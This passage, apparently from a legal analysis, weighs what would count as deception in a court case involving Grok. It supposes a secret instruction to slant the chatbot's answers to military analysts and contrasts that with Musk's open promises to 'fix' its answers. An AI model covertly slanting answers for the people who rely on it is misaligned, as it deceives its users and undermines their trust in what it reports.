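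If the full court adopts Henderson's reading instead, the government would need evidence of deception. A secret instruction to slant the answers given to military analysts would probably count, but Musk's promises to "fix" Grok's answers probably would not, because he makes them openly on X.
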